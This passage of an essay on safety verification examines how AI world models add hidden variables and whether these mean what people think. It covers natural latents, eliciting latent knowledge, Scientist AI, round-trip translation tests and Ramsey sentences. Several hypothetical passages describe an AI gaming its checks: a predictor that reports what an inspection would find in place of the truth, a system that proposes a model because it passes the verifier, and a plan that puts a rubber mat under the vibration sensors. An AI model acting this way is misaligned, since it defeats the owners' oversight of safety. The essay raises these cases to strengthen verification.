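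The researchers could score these names against the originals, which they had removed themselves. They also tried 24 predicates from a real set of rules about chemical structure. Some suggested names resembled the originals, but the researchers could not tell whether the names were meaningful overall and concluded that a chemist should decide.

*ADVENT* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to invent predicates as well as name them. The model proposes a name and a definition in the programming language Prolog. Prolog runs the definition on some of the examples, and the model revises it after seeing which ones satisfy it. This repeats for at most three rounds. The task was to learn nine kinds of poker hand. For "one pair", a model first proposed a predicate for cards of the same suit. The test showed that hands without a pair also satisfied it, and the model switched to a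 predicate for repeated ranks.

When the cards had no fixed order, a standard program with no invented predicates learned none of the nine concepts. With predicates from the language models, it succeeded in 58% of trials, and in 80% with the Prolog check, averaged over seven models with 45 trials each. A trial counted as a success only if the program found the known correct rule, so here too the researchers knew the answer in advance. The survey *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes using language models to solve predicate invention as a research programme, not a finished result.

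Prolog can check that a definition fits the examples, but a reader has to check that the name fits the definition. Some definitions use predicates that the model invented earlier, but a reader can trace these back to base predicates. A reader cannot do this when a variable has no readable definition.

### Variables from videos and experiments

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) looked for variables in plain video. One system they studied was a double pendulum, an arm that swings from the end of another arm. Physicists describe its state with four numbers, the angle and angular velocity of each arm, whereas a single video frame contains 49,152 numbers.

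The researchers trained a neural network to predict the next two frames from the last two, forcing the information through a much shorter list of numbers. They then estimated how many independent quantities the list contained by measuring how fast the number of neighbouring points grows with distance. That number grows in proportion to the distance on a line, to its square on a surface, and so on. Finally, a second network compressed the list to the estimated number of variables.

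Columbia Engineering (2022) reported an estimate of 4.7 variables for the double pendulum. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, which gave the right answer of four. That step relied on human knowledge of mechanics. The method also gave 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for a fire, but nobody knows the right number for either.

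The meaning of the four variables was less clear. Two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. The researchers compared the other two with velocities, energies and various combinations, but found no good match. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables but different ones, as one would expect if the data determine the variables only up to a relabelling.

In another test, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to calculate the familiar quantities from all four variables together, using measured values for 30% of the data. It recovered both angles to within about 10 degrees. The angular velocities were off by 88 and 127 degrees per second, which was much better than the same calculation from a simpler compression of the video. So the four variables together contain much of what physicists would want to know. But a flexible network can recover these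 quantities from almost any mixture of them, so its success is no evidence that any single variable matches a particular concept.

*AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025) avoids the difficulty by making the program record how to measure each concept. The system receives noisy data from 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs and slopes. It starts with only the objects, their geometry, and coordinates in space and time, by default without concepts of mass or energy. It searches for equations, and when a quantity stays constant in one experiment, the system stores it as a concept to try in others. On average it found about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including the conservation of energy and Newton's second law.

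One AI system in effect defined a ball's mass as how far a particular spring stretches when the ball hangs from it. Anyone with the spring can measure this variable, so nobody has to guess what it stands for. In some runs the system instead defined mass by how fast a ball on a spring oscillates. Physicists call the first quantity gravitational mass and the second inertial mass. The system found that the two always had the same numerical value and kept only one.

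That merger shows that a match can depend on the range of experiments. On the Moon, the same ball would stretch the same spring about a sixth as far but oscillate at the same rate. A program given data from both places could treat the two readings as interchangeable only after correcting for gravity.

Most added variables, such as the hidden compartments in Murphy's models, have neither a definition in base terms nor a measuring procedure. They have only a name and a role in the equations, and such names are a known source of confusion. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes the statistician Brian Everitt's complaint that investigators name their factors and then treat them as real.

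### Natural latents

In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when a match between two models is guaranteed in advance. Two agents, Alice and Bob, have each learned a probabilistic model of the same observations X₁ and X₂, such as readings from two groups of sensors. The models assign the same probabilities to the observations but may contain entirely different latent variables. In each model, X₁ and X₂ are independent given the latent, so the latent accounts for all the dependence between them. The question is under what conditions Alice can be sure that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever latent he uses.

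The answer combines two properties:

- A latent Λ *mediates* between X₁ and X₂ if they are independent once we know its value: P(x₁, x₂ | λ) = P(x₁ | λ) P(x₂ | λ).
- A latent Λ is *redundant* over X₁ and X₂ if we can work out its value from either one alone: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂.

A *natural latent* has both properties. For example, suppose a pump has two gauges, each showing a colour and a digit. The colours always agree, and the digits are random and unrelated. The colour is a natural latent, because either gauge reveals it and nothing else connects the gauges. If Alice's latent is the colour and Bob's is the colour together with the first gauge's digit, Bob's latent also mediates, and Alice's is a function of it. If Alice's latent includes the digit and Bob's is only the colour, Bob cannot work out Alice's latent from his. Hers still mediates, but it is not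 redundant, because the second gauge does not show that digit.

A natural latent is a function of every mediator. To prove this, let Λ be any mediator and let Λ′ be a redundant latent, so that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Given any value of Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are independent too. Two independent quantities that are always equal must be constant, so each value of Λ comes with exactly one value of Λ′. If both latents are natural, each is a function of the other.

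Wentworth and Lorell also prove that no weaker condition gives Alice her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He can also use X₂. If Alice's latent is a function of every latent Bob might choose, it must be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which makes it redundant. The proof depends on allowing Bob these odd choices. Mechanics do not use a complete sensor log as a concept, so an AI system's variable may match one of their concepts without being natural. They would have to discover this by comparing the two, because the theorem does not guarantee a match.

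If an AI system's variable is natural, people can calculate it from any concept of theirs that mediates between the same observations. To write a specification in their own terms, people need to calculate their concept from the AI system's variable, which they can do if the concept is natural, whatever mediating latent variable the system uses.

Exact natural latents are rare. The two pump alarms have none, because a function of V that always equals a function of H would have to be constant, and a constant does not explain why the alarms fire together. The theorem therefore allows for approximation, with uncertainty measured in bits of entropy (0 for certainty, 1 for a fair coin). If Λ mediates exactly and each observation alone leaves at most ε bits of uncertainty about Λ′, then Λ leaves at most 2ε bits. In the 0.2 model, uncertainty about Z is 0.72 bits initially and 0.36 bits after observing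 one alarm. The bound is 0.73 bits, which exceeds the initial uncertainty, so it guarantees nothing.

Now suppose the pump has more sensors, with 15 vibration alarms and 15 heat alarms, each with the same rates of 0.9 and 0.1, and all independent given Z. Either group alone leaves only about 0.00014 bits of uncertainty about Z, so any other mediator between the groups determines Z almost perfectly. Mechanics can check whether wear is such a mediator by opening a sample of pumps and sorting them by the condition of the bearing. If the vibration and heat readings are still correlated among pumps whose bearings are in the same condition, wear does not mediate, and the theorem does not connect it with Z.

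Wentworth and Lorell expect many ordinary concepts to be approximately natural. Their main physical example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium. Any sizeable part of the gas gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once we know the temperature, the detailed states of distant parts are almost independent. They also note that infants learn words from a handful of examples, which would be difficult if the infants had not already picked out most of the candidate meanings. This is good evidence that minds converge on similar concepts, but explanations other than natural latents would also fit it.

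The theorem's conditions depend on information, not on what causes what, so a display that lights up whenever most of the 30 alarms fire is also an approximately natural latent. The theorem also doesn't determine which function connects the two latents. Even if wear and Z determine each other, Z = 1 could correspond to either a worn bearing or a sound one. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to work out which words refer to which latents.

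### Statements in human language as variables

One could try to avoid the matching problem by building the model out of human concepts from the start. Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning researcher who co-wrote the guaranteed-safe paper, describes such a system, called Scientist AI, in his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*. In most probabilistic models, people give a variable its meaning by supplying labelled examples, but in Scientist AI each variable is a sentence, such as "the bearing of pump 3 is worn". *The Case for Scientist AI*, from LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, calls the central component the Predictor. It takes a statement and returns a probability, and its training target is the Bayesian posterior, the statement's probability given all the data.

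Much of what people write is false, so the developers would transform the training text. Statements they know to be true would appear as plain assertions, and all others as reports, such as "a mechanic wrote that the bearing is worn". According to *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), the system must then include "the bearing is worn" among the possible explanations of the report, and so must assign that statement a probability. Users can then ask about the bearing itself rather than about what a mechanic would write.

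This removes part of the difficulty with Z. The words in a sentence already have a history of use, which some philosophers think determines what they refer to, so nobody needs to invent a label afterwards. The drawback is that the system can only use variables that words can express. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the 2025 plan for Scientist AI, predicts that the system's theories will tend to be interpretable, as human theories are. But two of the four pendulum variables show that a compact and accurate description need not be interpretable.

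The main objection comes from work by Paul Christiano and collaborators on *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK), the task of getting an AI system to report what it knows about things people cannot observe. Training labels cover only what people can already judge. Suppose mechanics label bearings as worn or sound after an ordinary inspection, which misses cracks below the surface. One predictor might learn to report the condition of the bearing and another to report what an inspection would conclude. Both fit every label, unless the mechanics happened to catch a bearing whose condition differs from what an inspection would conclude. But they give different answers about bearings with hidden cracks, where an owner most needs the truth. This is close to Newman's problem, because the labels, like the base facts in that problem, leave open every interpretation that agrees with them.

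*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) distinguishes a *truthful* system, which gives true answers, from an *honest* one, which gives answers it believes. Developers can reward true answers only for variables they can observe, and they cannot directly reward honesty because they cannot see what an opaque system believes. In the paper's formal framework, the system's model and the true model contain the same variables. If an AI system organises the world differently, developers also face the ontology identification problem.

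Bengio replies that reports have their own wording, so the Predictor has less reason to confuse "an inspection would conclude that the bearing is worn" with "the bearing is worn". He also relies on how language models generalise. A system that has learned to use "cracked" and "below the surface" in cases people can check may combine them correctly in cases people can't check.

Bengio's third reply has a more modest aim, and he says it does not solve ELK. He proposes treating the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown", and training it on statements whose truth is certain. He argues that with enough data and computation, its "true" and "false" answers will be correct, even if it sometimes answers "unknown" when it could have worked out more. If users treat "unknown" as a reason not to act, they lose some useful actions but stay safe. For uncertain events such as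 future harm, he would ask whether the event's probability lies in a certain range, since that is either true or false.

The third reply works only if the Predictor's confidence carries over from checkable statements to uncheckable ones with the meaning unchanged. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proves that, with enough computation, the Predictor converges to the right probabilities on observable statements. That result does not cover cracks that no inspection finds. Asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, Bengio raised the possibility that the meaning of a latent sentence might drift. He has arguments against this but could not rule it out, and he suggested testing whether the system uses its sentences as an ordinary language model would. That test could reveal an eccentric use of "worn", but not a mistake the Predictor shares with ordinary language models,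 which learned from much the same text.

### Translating a theory into words and back

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a less demanding requirement for world models that a machine learns from data. The system would favour theories that a program can convert to natural language and back with very little error, so that people can inspect them. This sensible requirement would probably exclude a theory built on unexplained variables like those of the pendulum, and it would expose a description that left out the alarm rates, because nobody could rebuild the theory from it. But it would not show that the words in the description mean what readers take them to mean.

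Let E be the program that turns a theory T into text and D the program that turns text back into a theory. The test compares T with D(E(T)). Now let s be the operation that exchanges the words "worn" and "sound" wherever they occur in a text. Doing it twice restores the original. Define two new translators, E′, which applies E and then s, and D′, which applies s and then D. Then

D′(E′(T)) = D(s(s(E(T)))) = D(E(T))

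The new pair therefore has the same error as the old pair on every theory, however one measures error. For the pump, E′ would output "the bearing is sound in 20% of periods, and each alarm then fires 90% of the time". D′ would turn this back into the original equations, with P(Z = 1) = 0.2. A mechanic who read the output of E′ would leave the worn bearings in place and replace the good ones.

The same argument works for any one-to-one exchange of words, including "bearing" and "shaft". It is Putnam's permutation argument applied to a dictionary. The test shows that the two translators are consistent with each other, but they could both be wrong in the same way.

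Yu and colleagues described poker hands to language models as trains, to stop the models from using what they knew about poker. Cards became railway cars, suits became shapes, and ranks became load numbers, and every rule about trains could be converted back into the corresponding rule about poker. When the researchers asked a model what the data described, it consistently answered that this was a well-known puzzle about trains. When they replaced the words for suit and rank with generic names such as X₁ and X₂, the model immediately recognised poker, although the relations were the same. With neutral names, the model could match the relations to a game it had read about, and the structure alone could not have supplied that knowledge. The misleading names had led it to the wrong answer.

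If developers trained both translators only to reproduce theories, nothing would favour ordinary English over a private code, so the translators could swap words. Starting the training from a language model makes a wholesale swap of common words unlikely. Smaller errors are more plausible, such as the judges' confusion of "divisor" with "divisible". If the same model writes the text and reads it back, it may undo its own mistake when reading, without anyone noticing.

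In a better test, someone who had no part in the translation and does not know the theory reads the text and predicts what will happen to some pumps. If the translation had swapped the values of Z, a mechanic would object at once that alarms do not usually go off because a bearing is sound. A separately trained translator could do the same job with less effort, but the swap would pass again if the comparison counted two theories as equal whenever exchanging the values of Z turns one into the other. The text should therefore include a claim that connects Z with something people can do, for instance that fitting a new bearing sets Z to 0.

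Independent readers catch only errors that sound wrong. "The shaft is bent in 20% of periods" is as believable as "The bearing is worn in 20% of periods." If the translators had swapped the two faults, a mechanic who only read the text would probably accept it, and someone would have to open pumps to find the mistake.

A small inspection can be enough if the engineer chooses the pumps well. She settles the wording first, then sends a mechanic who does not know the program's prediction to pumps in which both alarms have just fired. If Z = 1 means "worn", the mechanic should find a worn bearing about 95% of the time. If the translators have swapped "worn" and "sound", the figure is about 5%. Each worn bearing multiplies the odds against a swap by 0.162/0.008, or about 20, so two multiply them by about 400.

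To tell bearing faults from shaft faults, a mechanic needs pumps that have only one of the two. If the plant has no such pumps, the mechanic has to repair one part at a time.

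## What a safety proof needs from the meaning of an added variable

Opening pumps and repairing one part at a time is slow, so the owner may first ask whether a safety proof needs this work. If every step follows from the axioms by valid rules, the conclusion holds under every interpretation of the symbols that makes the axioms true.

If an extended model M(b, z), with base variables b and an added variable z, implies a safety specification S(b) that mentions only base variables, then the Ramsey sentence ∃z M(b, z) implies S(b) too. The same is true of every other consequence of M in the base vocabulary. The safety proof therefore holds whether wear, a power surge or a coin satisfies M. Engineers who verify software have relied on this for decades, routinely adding variables that stand for nothing in the system they are checking.

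### Hidden variables in verification

Lamport and Merz (2017), in *Auxiliary Variables in TLA+*, explain the practice of adding variables in TLA+, a language for describing systems that change step by step. Their first example is a server that receives integers from a user. It answers "Hi" if a number is the largest so far, "Lo" if it is the smallest, "Both" if it is both and "None" if it is neither. An outsider sees only the inputs, the answers and whose turn it is, but a description of the server also needs some memory. One description uses a variable y that holds the set of all numbers received. Another uses variables min and max that hold only the smallest and largest. Both descriptions allow exactly the same visible behavior.

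To express this, Lamport and Merz *hide* the memory variables with an existential quantifier. The formula ∃y Spec₁ is true of a sequence of states if one can assign a value to y in every state so that the sequence satisfies Spec₁. This has the form of a Ramsey sentence, except that the realizer is a whole sequence of values. The claim that the two descriptions agree is then

(∃y Spec₁) ≡ (∃min, max Spec₂)

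To prove that the first description implies the second, one calculates min and max as the smallest and largest members of the set y. Computer scientists call such a translation a *refinement mapping*. No translation works in the other direction. After the inputs 5 and 3, min and max are 3 and 5, and a further input of 4 leaves them unchanged, while y changes from {3, 5} to {3, 4, 5}. Lamport and Merz therefore add a *history variable* h to the second description. It starts as the empty set and takes in each number as the server answers it, so y can be translated as h. They state a general theorem that hiding h gives back exactly the original description if expressions in the existing variables fix h's starting value and each step calculates its next value from those variables and h itself. The theorem holds because h's next value can always be calculated, so h can never block a step.

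Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport introduced *prophecy variables*, which predict the future, in 1991. An engineer needs one when the abstract description makes a choice earlier than the real system does. Suppose a system picks each integer only when sending it, but in the abstract description a hidden variable already holds the next integer to be sent. To connect the two, the engineer adds a variable p that starts as an arbitrary integer. The system may send an integer only if it equals p, and p then takes another arbitrary value. Any list of integers that the system might send matches some list of values for p, so hiding p gives the original system back. No part of the system foresees anything, and the engineer doesn't need to say what p refers to.

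Auxiliary variables are safe to use because of two properties that an AI system's variable may lack. First, they provably leave the other variables as free as before. Axioms 1 and 3, by contrast, rule out a dry pump with both alarms on, so a proof that uses them does not apply to a plant in that state. Second, auxiliary variables play no part in running the system. Lamport and Merz point out that engineers have to implement only the original variables. A controller that stops the pump "when Z = 1" needs a value for Z, perhaps from a formula over sensor readings, and its behaviour then depends on that formula. Dalrymple and colleagues avoid this problem in their formal definition, where a policy chooses its actions using only past observations and actions, not the hidden state.

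The argument that meaning doesn't matter is therefore sound only under certain conditions. Whether they hold depends on how the added variable enters the model and the specification.

### A variable that has a definition

If Padoa's test finds no disagreement, the axioms define the variable in terms of the base variables, and the engineer can replace it with that definition. Under axioms 1 to 4, "worn" means "leaks oil and has at least one alarm on". The rule "no worn pump may run" becomes "no pump may run that leaks oil and has an alarm on", which the owner can judge without a theory of wear. She may notice that the rule allows a pump with a badly scored bearing to run as long as its alarms are silent, which was hard to see in the original wording.

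Definitions that are equivalent under the axioms can differ if an axiom is false, so a careful engineer would use the widest one in a rule that stops pumps, which here is "at least two of the three signs are present". If the axioms are true, this rule stops the same pumps as the narrower definition would. If a pump has both alarms on and no leak, the rule stops it, while the narrower definition would let it run.

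When the definition is too long to write out, the symbol can stay in the model as an abbreviation. The owner then needs another way to review the definition, such as a list of situations in which a pump counts as worn.

### A specification that mentions only base variables

Suppose the axioms do not fix what Z means, and the specification is "both alarms fire together in at most 5% of periods". The specification does not mention Z, although the model uses Z to predict the alarms.

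The formal definition by Dalrymple and colleagues lets us state exactly why reference is unnecessary here. Their world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next state and observation. Their specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier calculates or estimates that number. Let each state be a pair (b, z), where b gives the values of the base variables and z the value of the added variable, and let f be any permutation of the values of z. If we replace (b, z) with (b, f(z)) everywhere in the model, every sequence of base values and observations keeps its probability under every policy. The verifier must therefore return the same number for any specification in base variables.

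However, the predictions have to be right when the system acts, which is a stronger condition than matching a log. Suppose an AI system plans to fit a new bearing at the start of every period. Its model includes the equation "a new bearing sets Z to 0", so the verifier calculates that the two alarms will fire together in 1% of periods and passes the plan. If Z is a power surge, new bearings have no effect on it, and the alarms will keep firing together in 17% of periods.

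To avoid this mistake, the engineer needed to know whether new bearings reduce the alarms. That question is about base variables and actions, so she did not need to settle what Z refers to. For a specification of this kind, the model's Ramsey sentence has to be true when the base vocabulary includes the actions. By Ketland's theorem, the truth of such a sentence requires little more than that the model fit the base facts, and the proof requires only that fit.

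A model can meet this condition for most plans and still fail for the one an AI system chooses. If 1,000 candidate plans are all unsafe and the model wrongly predicts that ten of them are safe, a system that searches the list for a plan that passes will choose one of those ten. The model was right about 99% of the candidates, but the chosen plan is unsafe. A model's average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that it is right about a plan chosen because it passed.

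With base variables, the owner can at least check the prediction while the plan is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keeping a trustworthy backup. The owner might switch to the backup if both alarms fire together in two or more of the first 20 periods. If periods are independent, this happens 1.7% of the time when the model is right and 88% of the time when surges are the cause. The method works for frequent events that do little harm, such as alarms, but not for a harm that must never happen, because the monitor would detect the error only after the harm had occurred.

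Even when a specification leaves out the added term, the engineers may want to keep it in the model for the inductive links that Raatikainen discusses. For example, a mechanic who checks the oil for filings could find that the model is wrong before the alarms reveal it.

### A specification that mentions the added variable

Under the rule "P(Z = 1) is at most 0.25", the model with P(Z = 1) = 0.2 passes and the model with 0.3 fails, although both fit the same log of two alarms. Swapping the two values of Z in the first model turns its pass into a failure. The same happens with the earlier rule that the pump may run with Z = 1 in at most 1% of periods, under a controller that stops the pump as soon as either alarm fires.

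| Model | P(Z = 1) | Rule: P(Z = 1) at most 0.25 | Periods in which the pump runs with Z = 1 | Rule: at most 1% of periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 model | 0.2 | Met | 0.2% | Met |
| 0.2 model, values exchanged | 0.8 | Violated | 64.8% | Violated |
| 0.3 model | 0.3 | Violated | 1.9% | Violated |
| 0.3 model, values exchanged | 0.7 | Violated | 63.1% | Violated |

A verifier that returns these results is correct in every row. All four models give the alarms the same frequencies, so nobody can choose between them from the log. An AI system that proposed the first row's model because it passes would break no rule of logic or statistics.

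A third alarm would determine the number, and agreeing that Z = 1 is the state with more frequent alarms would determine the labels. But the owner wanted to limit how long the pump runs with a worn bearing, and the rule does that only if Z stands for wear. To establish that it does, the engineer needs the kind of evidence that comes from opening pumps and replacing parts.

Sometimes she can rewrite the rule instead. Owners usually worry about worn bearings because they lead to breakdowns, which anyone can see. If the specification limits breakdowns, the rule no longer depends on Z's name, though Z may still appear in the model between the alarms and the breakdowns. Dalrymple and colleagues, following work by Sanjit Seshia and others, recommend a similar approach for self-driving cars. Nobody has formally defined correct object recognition for a camera system, but engineers can formally define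 safety for the whole car. This option is less attractive if the harm comes late or happens rarely. A rule about a disease that takes 20 years to develop will probably have to mention some hidden condition that precedes it.

### Two modules that share a symbol

Different AI systems may write different parts of a large model. Suppose one system writes an alarm module for the five pumps, with the axiom that every pump with an alarm on is worn. Another writes a maintenance module, with the axiom that every worn pump gets a new bearing tonight. The owner specifies that no pump with an alarm on may start tomorrow with its old bearing.

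The verifier proves the specification by combining the two axioms, that a pump with an alarm on is worn and that a worn pump gets a new bearing. But the mechanics order new bearings only for pumps with both alarms on, so p1 and p2 get them and p3 does not. Tomorrow p3 will start with its old bearing and its vibration alarm on.

Each module is acceptable by itself. The set {p1, p2, p3} satisfies the axiom of the alarm module, and {p1, p2} satisfies the axiom of the maintenance module, so both Ramsey sentences are true. The Ramsey sentence of the joined theory is false, because it requires a single set that contains p3 and contains only pumps with new bearings. In symbols,

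∃X A(X) ∧ ∃X B(X) does not imply ∃X (A(X) ∧ B(X))

Requiring each module to fix its own variable completely would not help either. If we add the converse of each axiom, the alarm module defines "worn" as "has an alarm on", and the maintenance module defines it as "gets a new bearing tonight". Both definitions are exact, but they classify p3 differently.

The modules are consistent, since both would be true in a plant that replaced all three bearings, so checking their consistency does not reveal the problem either. The contradiction appears only when the solver also receives the alarm record and the list of orders. The solver can then produce the interpolant "p3 is worn", from which the engineers can see exactly where the two uses of the word differ.

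Philosophers call this the *conjunction objection*. Hilary Putnam raised it against people who accept scientific theories only as useful for predicting observations. Scientists often combine two accepted theories and trust the predictions of the combination. This makes sense if both theories are true, because their conjunction is then true as well, but two theories that each merely fit the observations may not fit them when combined. Michael Friedman, who wrote on Newman with Demopoulos, made the same objection to Ramsey-style readings, on which a theory claims only that the observable facts fit into some larger structure. Friedman also argued that combining theories gives scientists more ways to test them. In the pump example, "p3 will get a new bearing" follows only from the two modules combined, and anyone can check it tonight.

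The objection mainly targeted Bas van Fraassen. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*, he held that accepting a theory involves believing only that it is empirically adequate, or roughly, right about everything observable. He replied in 1980 that scientists unify theories mainly by correcting them, not by simply joining them together. For example, a physiologist who studies how muscles tense against gravity on Earth cannot just add physics to get a theory of a person walking on the Moon in a spacesuit. Someone has to adjust the theories until they share models that cover the new situation.

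This is a fair description of careful scientists and good advice for engineers, but an automated verifier combines two lists of axioms into one and corrects neither. The realist says this is justified because both lists are true of the same property. An engineer who has no opinion about what "worn" stands for needs a different justification.

She could form one Ramsey sentence for the whole model, with a single quantifier over both modules, and check it against the base facts. Bohnert (2022), in *Communication by Ramsey-Sentence Clause*, calls the result "monolithic" because doing without theoretical terms, though possible in principle, requires packing the whole theory into a single sentence. For a large model, she would have to repeat the check whenever any module changed.

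The alternative is to give the two variables different names and add a separate axiom that every pump "worn" in the alarm module's sense is "worn" in the maintenance module's sense. The proof of the specification then explicitly depends on that axiom, so a reviewer can ask what supports it. The modules now share only base variables, so the choice of a realizer for one does not affect the choice for the other. If each module's Ramsey sentence is true, so is the Ramsey sentence for the two modules together. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss dividing large proofs into parts joined by interface contracts, which state what each part may assume about the others. If the contracts contain only base variables, each part can use any private variables.

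### Proving the specification for every admissible interpretation

When a specification has to mention a variable that the axioms leave open, the verifier can prove it for every interpretation that the axioms allow. Let T(X) be axioms 1 and 2 with X in place of "worn". The rule "no worn pump may run" becomes

∀X [T(X) → no pump in X runs]

The narrow set {p1, p2} and the wide set {p1, p2, p3} both satisfy T. Pump p3 counts as worn because it belongs to at least one admissible set, so none of these three pumps may run. The other readings of "worn" would give a different result.

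| How the rule treats "worn" | Pumps that may run |
|---|---|
| Lewis's 1970 definition: two sets play the role, so the word names nothing | All five |
| Ramsey's reading: some admissible set contains no running pump | p3, p4, p5 |
| Every admissible set contains no running pump | p4, p5 |

In the three-valued semantics, the last row requires the rule to be true, not merely indeterminate. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest something similar for human behaviour, which nobody can model both readably and precisely. The world model would specify a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier would check that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

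If no set satisfies the axioms, the formula's "for every X that satisfies T" covers nothing, and the rule is automatically true. For example, if the AI system adds axiom 3 and p1 is dry, axioms 1 and 3 contradict the record, and the verifier would approve running all five pumps. The proof therefore needs a check that the Ramsey sentence is true of the actual base facts. If a pump is found with both alarms on and no leak, the guarantee no longer applies, and the safe response is to switch to the backup.

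The method also works with probabilities. The log of two alarms is consistent with every value of P(Z = 1) between about 0.16 and 0.40. As P(Z = 1) rises, the share of periods in which the cautious controller runs the pump with Z = 1 rises from 0 to about 4.8%. So a limit of 1% on this share fails, while a limit of 5% passes for every two-valued Z that fits the log, provided that Z = 1 denotes the state in which alarms are more frequent. Without that condition, versions with the two labels swapped would also be allowed, and no upper limit on P(Z = 1) below one half could pass.

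Treating every pump with a single alarm as worn makes the pumps less useful, because each would stand idle 35% of the time instead of 17%. In the log, both alarms fire in 17% of periods and exactly one fires in 18%. If Z is wear and the 0.2 model is right, the bearing is sound in four out of five of the extra stops. Under the 0.3 model, it would be worn in 63% of them, which makes the stops easier to justify.

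Sometimes no plan satisfies the rules under every interpretation. Suppose a second rule forbids taking a sound pump out of service. Under the narrow set, p3 is sound and must run, but under the wide set it is worn and must stop, so no plan satisfies both rules under both interpretations. The problem is worse for variables that introduce new objects, for the reason Newman gave. For the sealed pumps, the axioms count the bearing of p1 as worn, but any of the five hidden objects could be that bearing. A rule against reusing worn bearings would therefore forbid reusing any of them.

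In such cases the method at least shows which fact is worth checking. The two interpretations of W differ only over p3, so inspecting p3 once resolves the conflict. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using AI systems to find examples on which two candidate specifications differ, and the same search works for two interpretations of one variable.

Even a proof over all admissible interpretations protects the owner only if the property she cares about, wear in the mechanics' sense, is one of those interpretations. Suppose a mechanic finds a scored bearing in p4, whose alarms are silent. Then axiom 2 is false of real wear, no admissible set contains p4, and the proof does not rule out running it. The engineer no longer has to show that "worn" means wear and nothing else, but she does have to show that the axioms are true of wear. That is a smaller task, and she can begin by opening a few pumps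 with silent alarms.

### How these cases fall on the paper's scales

Dalrymple and colleagues rank each of the three components by how much safety it would give if it worked. World models run from Level 0 to Level 5, specifications from 0 to 7 and verifiers from 0 to 10. The top verifier level is a proof short enough for people to read and check. But a Level 10 proof about Z proves nothing about bearings unless somebody has connected the two. People need not understand a formal proof if they trust the few hundred lines of code that check it, as the paper notes, but there is no comparable shortcut for the specification.

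The scale for world models matters more here. At Level 1 the model is a trained black-box simulator, which has no list of added variables to examine. At Level 2 a machine learns to generate causal models, and people check whether it gives enough weight to human-made models. This check is useful for known science but gives no information about a variable that no human model contains. At Level 3 human experts in the field fully audit the causal models, so they can read Z's equations and work out which of the cases above applies.

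At Level 4, somebody has formally verified that the model is a sound abstraction of physical law. The proof explicitly relates physical states to states of the model. For the pump, it might state that Z = 1 whenever the scratches in the bearing are deeper than a given number of micrometres. This defines Z in physical terms, so its meaning is as settled as the meaning of those terms. According to the paper, this approach is very ambitious, and computing and checking such models would take immense resources. Level 5 has no world model, and therefore no added variables, because the specification covers all possible worlds.

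Different parts of one system may have models at different levels. A plant might have a Level 4 model of its sensors and a Level 3 model of everything that happens inside the pumps. If a proof about the controller uses both, its claims about wear are no more reliable than the Level 3 model.

On the specification scale, Level 3 covers hand-written rules for limited, tractable properties. These rules usually contain only base variables, so the added variables don't need to refer to anything. Level 5 covers specifications that AI systems assemble from parts people have audited. If one of those parts is Z, the owner must again ask what Z stands for.

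At Level 4, the specification is a logical formula, but some of its predicates are neural networks that have learned to connect a human concept with physical states. Suppose a network takes the readings of 30 sensors and returns "worn" or "not worn". This predicate has an explicit definition in the sense of Beth's theorem, because the same readings always produce the same answer, so Padoa's test would find nothing wrong. The difficulty is that the network decides every case by a rule nobody can read, whereas the axioms for W are easy to read but leave p3 open.

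Proving a rule for every admissible interpretation therefore doesn't help, since only one exists. The question is whether the network's answers match the concept, especially in situations that a capable system has sought out. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy for harm can track people's judgements well in normal situations but stop tracking them when a system optimises for it. For instance, a plan might satisfy the rule "no worn pump may run" by putting a rubber mat under the vibration sensors, so that a worn pump's readings look like those of a sound one.

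More training data may not remove the gap. When people learn a specification as a reward function, most sources of data fail to identify the function uniquely, even in unlimited amounts. The paper cites several proofs of this, which parallel the results about latent variables. Hidden cracks raise the same problem as eliciting latent knowledge, because the owner most needs a rule about them where nobody can check the network's answer.

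### What an audit of roles can certify

Experts who review an added variable by reading its equations can learn a lot without deciding what the variable stands for. They can find out whether the axioms define it, and if so, how. They can check whether the extended model excludes any behaviour of the base variables that the original model allowed, and request evidence for each exclusion. They can confirm that something satisfies the equations given the recorded facts. For each theorem in the guarantee, they can use a solver to check whether the result would change under a different admissible interpretation. They can also search for symbols that occur in more than one module.

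Such an audit cannot show that Z is wear, because a model in which Z is a power surge may have the same equations. It also cannot show that the list of hidden variables is complete, or that predictions will hold for actions nobody has tried. A good translation into English does not solve these problems, since two translators that share an error can pass the round-trip test. Names may even make an audit worse. A reviewer who sees "bearing worn" next to an alarm rate of 0.9 will find the equation plausible partly because of the name. Auditors could guard against this by first showing reviewers the equations with neutral names such as "factor 17" and asking what evidence would support them.

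Such an audit cannot establish the paper's third criterion for a guaranteed-safe system, which is that the world model should cover all potential effects of the AI system relevant to the specification and, where feasible, overestimate them. Critics of Dalrymple's plan have asked how a model could do this for computers, where an attacker may exploit an undiscovered flaw. Defenders answered that the model need not list the flaws, because the verifier can reject any action for which the model cannot rule out harm. This is the same trade as counting p3 among the worn pumps, and the verifier will reject more harmless actions as the model leaves more things open.

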